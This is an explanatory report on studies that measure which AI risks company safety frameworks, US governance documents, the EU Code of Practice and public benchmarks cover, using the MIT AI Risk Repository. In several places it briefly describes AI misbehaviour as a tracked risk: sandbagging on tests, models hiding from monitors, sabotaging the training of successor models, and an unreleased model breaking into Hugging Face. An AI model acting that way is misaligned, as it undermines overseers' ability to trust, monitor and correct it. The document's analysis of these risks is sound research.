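# Which AI risks do safety frameworks cover? Studies that check frameworks against lists of known risks

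## How the studies work, and the MIT AI Risk Repository

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, in which they set out which severe risks they will test their models for and what they will do if a model crosses a given threshold. Researchers have compiled much broader lists of AI risks, ranging from biased hiring software to mass unemployment. In a coverage study, researchers take one of these lists and check which of its risks are addressed in a set of documents such as safety frameworks. The best-known list for this purpose is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland.

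### Safety frameworks since the Seoul summit

METR, an organisation that studies how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. The first company piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments organised in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Signatories without a safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

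More organisations signed later. METR counts twelve published safety frameworks. Its index of them, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also names six signatories that had not produced one when METR compiled it, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The frameworks have since gained legal weight, so an omission matters more than it did when they were entirely voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

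The signatories of the Seoul pledge promised a safety framework "focused on severe risks", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Because that scope is narrow, we should expect such a framework to leave out some of the risks on a full list of AI risks, and the interesting question is which ones.

### A list, some documents and a coding rule

A coverage study has three parts: a list of risks, a set of documents, and a coding rule that settles when a passage counts as addressing a risk. Picture a grid with one row for each document and one column for each risk. The researchers apply the coding rule to every cell and mark it yes or no. A row then yields the document's coverage share:

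**coverage share = number of listed risks the document addresses ÷ number of risks on the list**

A column instead gives the percentage of documents that address one risk. Studies report both figures as "coverage", so it helps to check which one a study is using.

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, addresses 2 of the 24 categories on the MIT list, one for cyberattacks and weapons and one for AI with dangerous capabilities. Its coverage share is 2/24, or 8%. The paper is about extreme risks, so this low share isn't a defect. A low share shows that a document is narrow but doesn't show whether it should be broader.

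The coding rule affects a study's results more than the formula suggests. Suppose a company writes one sentence acknowledging that AI may eliminate jobs, then does nothing about it. The company has covered job loss under a rule that counts mentions, but not under one that requires a test or an enforceable duty. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a lenient rule to study public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. It counted any public statement in which a company recognises that a risk exists or is relevant, whether or not the statement describes a response. A stricter rule applied to the same documents would give lower numbers, so shares from studies with different rules are not directly comparable.

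Language models now do much of the reading. Saeri and colleagues used one to code the relevant passages of 539 documents, and people then reviewed every resulting pairing of a company with a risk. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which compares the risks that developers anticipate with incidents that have happened, used a model to classify each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This repetition filters out random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

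Researchers can also choose how finely to apply the list. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted news coverage only into the MIT list's seven broad domains, so articles about data-centre emissions and unemployment fall into the same domain.

### Building the MIT list

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to merge existing lists of AI risks. They argued that authors used the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, so nobody could see the whole field. On 4 April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for English-language works that combined a term for AI with a term such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and a term such as "risk" or "harm". They wanted broad classifications, so they left out works about a single industry,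 place or type of risk.

The search produced 17,288 records, and the team used active learning to screen them. Two reviewers first labelled a random sample of 264 records by hand. Software trained on those labels then ranked the remaining records by likely relevance, and updated the ranking as the reviewers worked down the list. The reviewers stopped after meeting several conditions, including 50 irrelevant records in a row.

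The danger is that reviewers miss a relevant paper because it is far back in the queue, and this nearly happened. The team had picked four key papers in advance as a check. The first model found three of them but ranked the fourth several thousand records further down. When the reviewers switched to a different model, the missing paper appeared within the first two records. They also followed citations in both directions and asked experts what they had overlooked.

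This gave them 43 documents, from which they extracted 777 risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records the addition of 13 documents in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, appeared in *Patterns* in March 2026 and draws on 74 documents and 1,725 risks. For the updates, the team accepted 31 of 122 suggestions from experts, authors and members of the public, and did not repeat the database search. The newer part of the list therefore depends partly on who chose to write in.

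To sort the risks, the team used "best fit" framework synthesis, a method in which researchers start with an existing classification and revise it where it doesn't fit. They started with *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2022), which has six areas of risk. One author tried to fit 100 of the extracted risks into it. The risks that most often didn't fit involved AI systems that fail or behave unsafely, attacks on AI systems, races between developers, and weak governance. The team added a seventh area and several new categories. After a second batch of 100, they widened the categories beyond language models. On the third pass, they worked through the remaining 577 risks and separated AI that pursues its own goals from AI that has dangerous capabilities.

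The starting point shaped the result. Weidinger and colleagues already had an area for environmental and socioeconomic harms, but the MIT team had to add a category for AI that acts against human goals, which is now a central concern in the debate over AI safety.

### Seven domains, 24 subdomains

The list has two levels, which the MIT team calls domains and subdomains. The percentages below are the shares of reviewed documents that contain at least one risk from each domain, first for the 43 documents in the 2024 version and then for the 74 in the 2026 version.

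| Domain | Subdomains | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination; 1.2 toxic content; 1.3 unequal performance across groups | 71% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 loss of privacy; 2.2 security weaknesses in AI systems | 68% | 67% |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 false or misleading information; 3.2 pollution of the information ecosystem | 44% | 47% |
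| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud and scams | 68% | 73% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 excessive trust in AI and unsafe use; 5.2 people losing control over their own decisions | 41% | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6.1 concentration of power; 6.2 inequality and worse employment; 6.3 human work losing its value; 6.4 competitive dynamics between developers or states; 6.5 governance failure; 6.6 damage to the environment | 73% | 77% |
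| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks | 76% | 78% |

Subdomain 4.2 is the clearest case of misuse, meaning harm that people cause by deliberately using AI as a tool. Subdomain 7.1 is the closest to loss of control, where people can no longer monitor, correct or stop an AI system. Subdomain 7.2 falls between them because it covers abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, whether a criminal or the AI system itself uses them.

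Epistemic harms, which damage what people know and the sources of information they share, fall mainly under domain 3. Subdomain 3.1 covers falsehoods that an AI system produces by accident. Subdomain 3.2 covers the slower process by which personalised content leaves different groups with different beliefs about what is real. Deliberate disinformation falls under subdomain 4.1.

Domain 6 has the most varied mix of risks of the seven domains. Many are structural, meaning the harm arises from how AI changes an economy or a society rather than from one identifiable act or failure. Job loss is a clear example. Competitive dynamics (6.4) and governance failure (6.5) differ slightly, because a race between developers or a regulator who cannot keep up does much of its damage by making other harms on the list more likely. A company that doesn't mention domain 6 could be leaving out its electricity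 use or the pressure on it to release a model too early.

The team also built a causal taxonomy, which records whether a source attributes a risk to people or to AI, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. In the 2026 version, the sources attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to people, and place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. Coverage studies mostly use the domains.

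### What the lists themselves cover

Slattery and colleagues sorted 74 documents on AI risk into categories they devised, in effect carrying out a coverage study of the literature. The typical document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. Coverage ranges from 1 subdomain, in a report by Hammond and colleagues that deals only with multi-agent risks (those that come from AI systems interacting with one another), to 20, in a catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues. Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of the documents. AI welfare, which concerns the possible mistreatment of AI systems that turn out to be sentient, appears in 3%.

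The 2024 figures still circulate. The list then had 23 subdomains, the mean coverage share was 34% and the highest was 70%. The current subdomain percentages average 35%, so adding 31 documents has barely changed the mean.

All these numbers describe lists of risks, not company safety frameworks. The two are easy to confuse because the MIT researchers routinely call the lists "frameworks". The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy introduced the project with the percentage of "frameworks" that mention privacy or misinformation. ITPro, in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, reported that "the frameworks were most likely to address risks in system safety", along with socioeconomic and environmental harms. A reader who took those for company documents would conclude that AI companies pay close attention to inequality and emissions, which is nearly the opposite of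 what their critics allege. Occasionally a document is both a risk list and a safety framework. The December 2025 update added the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a guide to managing risks that also classifies them.

The table also shows that socioeconomic and environmental harms appear in 77% of the lists, one percentage point below system safety, and above misuse. Companies that leave these harms out of their frameworks therefore cannot claim that researchers never raised them. Allaham and colleagues also found that these harms were the most common category of risk in their sample of English-language news from six countries.

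The 77% for domain 6 includes every document that contains at least one risk from any of the domain's six subdomains. Coverage of the individual subdomains is lower and rather uneven. Inequality and worse employment (6.2) appears in 44% of the documents, concentration of power (6.1) in 41%, environmental harm (6.6) in 38%, and competitive dynamics (6.4) in only 21%. By comparison, cyberattacks and weapons (4.2), a single subdomain of domain 4, appears in 60%.

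The documents cover epistemic harms less often. False or misleading information (3.1) appears in 37% of them and pollution of the information ecosystem (3.2) in 16%, so the criticism that these harms are neglected applies to some extent to the researchers too.

### Limits of the list

Neil Thompson, one of the project's authors, told ITPro that the team wanted a "comprehensive checklist" for finding shortcomings in how organisations respond to risk. Researchers have used it this way, with some mapping OpenAI's safety framework onto it. The MIT team has also worked with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to map more than 1,000 governance documents, as CSET reported in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). Any weakness in the checklist affects all of this work.

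The main weakness is in the coding. One reviewer coded each risk and consulted the team where that seemed useful. Document screening was more careful, since two people worked independently. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same categories. Two teams could apply the list to the same company document and get different coverage shares, and without such a test nobody can say how large a difference to expect. The team placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%) in a domain or subdomain and could not place the rest.

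Another problem is that each risk must go into the single category that fits it best, even though the domains overlap, as the authors acknowledge. AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious use, and the coder's choice lowers the count for the other domain. This may partly explain the low figure for domain 3, since subdomain 4.1, which includes deliberate disinformation, appears in 51% of the documents. Subdomains 4.2 and 7.2 overlap in the same way. If a company tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, a coder could reasonably file the test under either, or under both if the study allows it. When a safety framework addresses only a few subdomains, one such decision noticeably changes its coverage share.

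The restriction to English probably matters too, though it is hard to say how much. A few Chinese documents were included, but a risk discussed mainly in other languages could be missing from the list. A coverage study checks only for risks on its list, so it would not detect the omission.

Finally, the list doesn't include how likely or how serious each risk is. In the coverage share, AI welfare counts as much as cyberattacks and weapons. A company could raise its score by dropping one grave risk and adding a paragraph on each of five minor ones. Slattery and colleagues left assessing likelihood and severity to later work, and members of the team have since asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 risks.

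## What company safety frameworks cover

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) mapped OpenAI's safety framework onto the MIT list in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Saeri also helped to build the list, so the coding probably follows its creators' intentions fairly closely. The team read version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, in which OpenAI says it will test its models for three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI systems themselves.

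### OpenAI's framework and the 24 subdomains

Coggins and colleagues based their coding rule on affordance theory, which studies what actions an object makes possible and for whom. Their version grades how strongly an object pushes people towards an action. A document *allows* a test if it leaves people free to run it, which includes not mentioning the test at all. It *requests* a test if it calls for one that people can still avoid, and *demands* a test if they cannot avoid it. The team assigned one of these labels to each subdomain, and distinguished requests for systematic evaluation from requests for research.

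| Coding | Subdomains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Demands evaluation | none | 0 |
| Requests some evaluation | 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 6.5 governance failure; 7.2 dangerous capabilities | 3 |
| Requests some research only | 6.4 competitive dynamics; 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.3 lack of capability or robustness | 3 |
| Allows evaluation | all the others | 18 |

The share of the 24 risk subdomains that OpenAI's framework covers depends on what counts as coverage. If only requested evaluation counts, the share is 3/24, or 12.5%. If requested research counts too, it is 6/24, or 25%. Counting only demands would give 0%, and counting everything OpenAI allows would give 100%. Coggins and colleagues use the 12.5% figure and conclude that OpenAI gives low priority to the other 21 subdomains.

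OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability, which correspond to the three subdomains with a requested evaluation, but not one to one. Two of them, biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, fall under subdomain 4.2. The third, AI self-improvement, accounts for both subdomains 6.5 and 7.2.

OpenAI tests whether a model could speed up AI development so much that the company's own oversight could no longer catch new risks. The team coded this test as governance failure (6.5), where oversight fails to keep pace with AI. That coding is reasonable but easy to misread, because this test is the only requested evaluation in domain 6, socioeconomic and environmental harms, and it doesn't measure what a model does to jobs, inequality or the environment. Without this entry, the share falls to 2/24, or 8%, the same as for the 2023 Google DeepMind paper on extreme risks.

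On competitive dynamics (6.4), OpenAI says it could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities. It would first have to confirm the release and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Coggins and colleagues coded this as requested research, but they think its purpose is to make OpenAI more tolerant of dangerous releases. The conditions are stricter than that summary suggests, but the clause still lets OpenAI relax its safeguards during a race, and a plan to slow the race down would get the same mark in the table.

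A requested evaluation may also cover only a small part of a subdomain. In subdomain 4.2, OpenAI asks for tests on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. It asks only for research, not tests, on nuclear and radiological weapons, and for nothing on lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

However, OpenAI tests for some of the 18 "allowed" risks elsewhere. When it assessed its o3 and o4-mini models, it checked for disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), hallucinations, bias and the identification of people in images. Counting these checks would add roughly five subdomains from the first three domains, but the gap in domain 6 would remain because none of them concerns employment, inequality or the environment.

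The finding that OpenAI demands nothing rests on a strict standard. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, appoints the safety advisory group, sets the resources for testing and can make decisions without the group. The board may reverse those decisions, but Coggins and colleagues also code this as a request rather than a demand, partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Hardly any voluntary document could count as demanding anything by that standard, so the 0% is evidence about self-regulation in general and very little evidence about which risks OpenAI chose.

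### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

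Most of the criteria behind these percentages concern how a company handles the risks it has already chosen, so an 18% score doesn't mean that it addresses 18% of known risks. These criteria include whether the company states how much risk it will accept, whether it names its safeguards in advance, and who can overrule whom. Risk identification is one of four equally weighted parts, and the choice of known risks is only one element of that part. A company could ignore all of domain 6 and lose few or no points.

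Criterion 1.1.1 covers the classification of known risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest four risk domains: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research and development (AI that speeds up the building of more AI). None of the four is economic or environmental. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four, and it scored 43%. OpenAI did not cover manipulation but got the top score, 63%, because it split the risks of autonomous AI into finer categories. Companies can therefore score higher by giving more detail about familiar risks, and they do not seem to need to address jobs, inequality or emissions to score well.

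Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI their highest mark, 63%, partly for "tracked subcategories" such as autonomous replication and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement that came with the April 2025 version, lists these as "Research Categories", which did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for them, and the other study codes them as research only.

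The two studies agree, though, on how broad the frameworks are. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four risk domains, drawn from much the same short list. Some leave out parts of that list. Cohere, for instance, explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks and AI systems that copy themselves. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. G42's framework came third overall, and SaferAI had helped to write it, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

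All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on another criterion, whether they have a process for finding risk domains that nobody has listed yet. If a company has no procedure for adding to its initial list, an omitted risk will probably stay omitted until a regulator or critic raises it.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, which makes the comparison fairer because some companies publish far more than others. They also assumed that companies do what their frameworks say. As a result, a company with good unpublished practices scores badly, and one that breaks its promises may score well. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document that describes a model and its test results), although it had committed to sharing such results.

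### The frameworks in force in late 2026

Both studies describe documents that companies have since revised or supplemented. The three companies at the centre of the debate now rely on four main documents.

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own account of the most serious risks. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

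| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | threshold | threshold | threshold | threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | research only | research only | threshold | none |
| Cyberattacks | threshold | threshold | threshold | none |
| Harmful manipulation | none | named, no threshold | exploratory threshold | none |
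| AI that speeds up AI research | threshold | threshold | threshold | threshold |
| AI that evades human control | research only | exploratory threshold | threshold | threshold |
| Job loss, inequality, environmental harm | none | none | none | none |
| Accidental falsehoods, loss of shared reality | none | none | none | none |

The last two rows support the usual criticism of these frameworks, but the rows above them vary more than that criticism implies. "Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control" describes the companies as a group better than it describes each one. Anthropic, for example, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but no separate one for cyberattacks.

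Companies have given loss of control more prominence since Coggins and colleagues coded their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI treated most of it as a research topic. Its newer document sets out three tiers, the highest for a model that can work alone for long periods and hide from those monitoring it. OpenAI still calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Google has a warning level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the work of people who rely on them, for example by manipulating how a company trains the next model.

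By the stricter of Coggins and colleagues' two cutoffs, Google's current framework covers about five subdomains, or 21%. These are 4.1 for manipulation, 4.2 for weapons and cyberattacks, 7.1 and 7.2 for misaligned and dangerous AI, and 6.5 if automated AI research again counts as governance failure. Anthropic's framework covers three or four. These figures are rough, since another coder could place manipulation elsewhere, but they would have to be far too low for either framework to cover even half the list.

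Companies have also lowered the level of harm at which a risk counts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's May 2026 document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Google's April update introduced "Tracked Capability Levels". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, later updated by Google DeepMind) describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. One of these levels covers weapons attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Both changes add smaller disasters of kinds the companies already covered. Mass unemployment of any size would still fall outside OpenAI's numerical test because it does not arise from a single incident.

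Stelling and colleagues' score of 34% for Anthropic may now be too high or too low, because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, which has since been rewritten. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed in earlier versions to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It has also added regular risk reports and plans for outside review. The policy still covers only a narrow set of risks.

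### Manipulation, dropped and restored

Manipulation is the only risk close to epistemic harm that companies have added to and removed from their frameworks. OpenAI used to rate its models on persuasion, and released its o1 model with a "Medium" rating for it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

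Google did the opposite five months later, when Flynn and colleagues announced a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, causing severe harm. Google still labels the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

The OpenAI document of May 2026 lists harmful manipulation again, including influence operations and election interference, probably because of the document's legal purpose. But OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and, unlike for the other three risks in the document, does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. It argues that for manipulation, monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations, which depend on who is using a model and how many accounts they control. With this approach, OpenAI covers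 manipulation under a coding rule that requires only a mention, but not under one that requires a test.

Even Google's threshold covers only some epistemic harms. It applies when someone misuses a model's ability to manipulate people, so it is closest to deliberate influence at scale (4.1). It does not cover accidental falsehoods (3.1) or the gradual pollution of the information ecosystem (3.2), because neither involves someone misusing a model in this way. Stelling and colleagues accurately describe Google as covering manipulation, but that does not mean its framework covers misinformation.

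### Traces of wider harms

The current frameworks mention structural risk in places. Google says that AI able to speed up AI research could heighten "misalignment, misuse and structural risks" and might reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields where fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power, such as energy and robotics. A lenient coder could count Anthropic's framework as covering concentration of power (6.1).

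A stricter coder would look at what the companies measure. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably linked to automation. Its test for acceleration includes a doubling of the rate of progress. The replacement test comes close to measuring job loss, but Anthropic uses it as a warning about how fast AI might advance and doesn't assess what happens to the researchers.

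OpenAI may change the scope of its Preparedness Framework again. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still applied the existing framework and judged that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, deals with containing models in research, monitoring their behaviour and protecting against misuse and misalignment. Both events behind the rewrite concern risks that the framework already covered, so there is little reason to expect the new version to cover economic or environmental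 harm.

Google and Anthropic both say they deal with other risks outside their safety frameworks, Google through its wider responsibility and safety practices, and Anthropic through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. A usage policy can forbid customers to run a disinformation campaign, but it helps much less with unemployment, which can result from customers using a model exactly as the company intended.

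## What laws, tests, incidents and disclosures cover

American lawmakers and officials rarely mention unemployment or data-centre emissions in the documents they have written about AI, even though these may look like problems for governments rather than for the companies that build AI models. They mention AI that pursues its own goals about as rarely, although companies now give that risk a prominent place in their safety frameworks.

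### A thousand governance documents

The evidence comes mainly from the MIT and CSET mapping project, which applies the 24 subdomains to the documents in AGORA. In an October 2025 pilot, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents, according to CSET. An update in April 2026 brought the total above 1,000.

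The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on every subdomain. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 means it describes explicit measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph. To count as covering a risk, a document has to address the risk itself. For example, a bill that sets up an AI oversight board shouldn't count as covering governance failure (6.5) unless it describes how oversight might fail.

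The model didn't apply that rule reliably. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that it tended to find coverage wherever a document used the language of governance, and governance failure came out as one of the most covered risks. The initiative's *AI Governance Map* tells readers to disregard that result because the model misapplied the category. The test also used only six documents, and the initiative is still working on a systematic validation. The mapping is good enough to separate risks that appear often from risks that hardly appear, but small differences between subdomains mean little.

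Apart from governance failure, the most covered risks are security weaknesses, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluing of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. Most of the documents come from the United States, mainly from the federal government, and many are proposals rather than laws in force. The ranking therefore reflects what American officials and legislators write about, and other countries could have different priorities.

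*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the same scores to examine 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Its counts show that the drop is steep.

| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 |
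| 2.1 Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency | 163 (24%) | 72 |
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 25 |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem | 41 (6%) | 12 |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| 6.2 Inequality and worse employment | 36 (5%) | 7 |
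| 6.1 Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| 6.3 Human work losing its value | 16 (2%) | 0 |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Most of domain 6 is nearly as absent here as in company safety frameworks, so the companies aren't unusual in leaving it out. But federal documents often mention privacy and transparency, which are at the top of the table, while the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set no threshold for either. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives economic risks the lowest average score of any category, but it gives alignment and control the highest, so the results evidently depend on which policies are included.

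These percentages aren't directly comparable with those for the risk lists, because people who compile a list try to be broad, while a bill usually deals with one subject. It is fairer to compare how the risks rank in each group than to compare the percentages.

Hung and colleagues focused mainly on sectors, comparing the documents with ratings from the 272 experts surveyed by the MIT team. The experts' median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on each risk domain mention that sector. Health care shows a similar mismatch. Public administration, which the experts considered less vulnerable to most risks, appears in more than half of the documents on each domain.

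Banks and hospitals already operate under many laws that affect AI without being about it. AGORA generally leaves those laws out, so the result doesn't show that either sector lacks regulation. The same caution applies to domain 6. A limit on power-station emissions applies to the electricity a data centre buys, and unemployment insurance pays people whatever caused them to lose their jobs. Hung and colleagues also gave every document equal weight, so a narrow bill that never passed counts as much as a major executive order.

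### The four risks in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union has been more explicit about which risks AI companies must examine. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) applies only to providers of models "with systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable models.

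Every provider that follows the chapter must assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Because weapons and cyber offence share a subdomain on the MIT list, the mandatory part of the code covers only three or four of the list's 24 subdomains (13% to 17%), about as much as a typical company framework.

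Providers must also look for other systemic risks. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, lists the areas to consider: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. The examples include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. A lenient coder could therefore count discrimination, and perhaps job loss, as covered by the code. A strict coder would count only the four specified risks, because the provider itself judges whether its model poses any other systemic risk.

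OpenAI's May 2026 framework for regulators covered the same four areas, so it included manipulation again. Regulators seem to widen a company's framework much more when they name a risk than when they give a general instruction to consider society's well-being.

### What developers and public benchmarks test

Companies also test for risks that their safety frameworks omit, as OpenAI did when it checked o3 for bias. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined how well developers report such tests. They read 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They also interviewed developers.

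The study compared developers' own reporting with outside researchers' work on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

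Outsiders can measure bias by questioning a finished model, but they can't learn how much electricity its training consumed or what its content moderators earned that way. Reuel and colleagues point out that only the developer can answer such questions authoritatively. In the interviews, developers indicated that they gave these disclosures low priority unless compliance with rules or customers' decisions to adopt a product depended on them.

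Even this study of social impact leaves out most of what critics say is missing from safety frameworks. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on inequality, concentrated authority and society at large because these depend on how people use a model after release. This makes sense for a study of what developers can test before release, but it means the results cover emissions and moderators' working conditions, not unemployment.

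Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, appear at first to have the opposite gap from company frameworks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the model abilities and tendencies named in the Code of Practice. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the sorting after checking its judgements against 597 questions that experts had labelled by hand. They then decided which abilities and tendencies are relevant to each of the code's four main risks.

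| Risk in the EU code | Share of questions that bear on it | Questions that test the central ability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

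The 88.2% figure is misleading because Prandi and colleagues counted questions on hallucination and bias as manipulation questions, and these make up nearly all of the total. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Many of the hallucination questions are also ordinary exam questions from MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge. The team treated wrong answers to these as hallucinations, but a model may get a chemistry question wrong because it doesn't know much chemistry.

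Bias gets a lot of attention largely because of one benchmark, BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes and supplies about 96% of all the bias questions. The low figures for the other three risks may even overstate how well they are covered. Most of the questions under loss of control come from the category for misalignment with human intent, and these largely test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could answer every one correctly and still deceive the people who monitor it.

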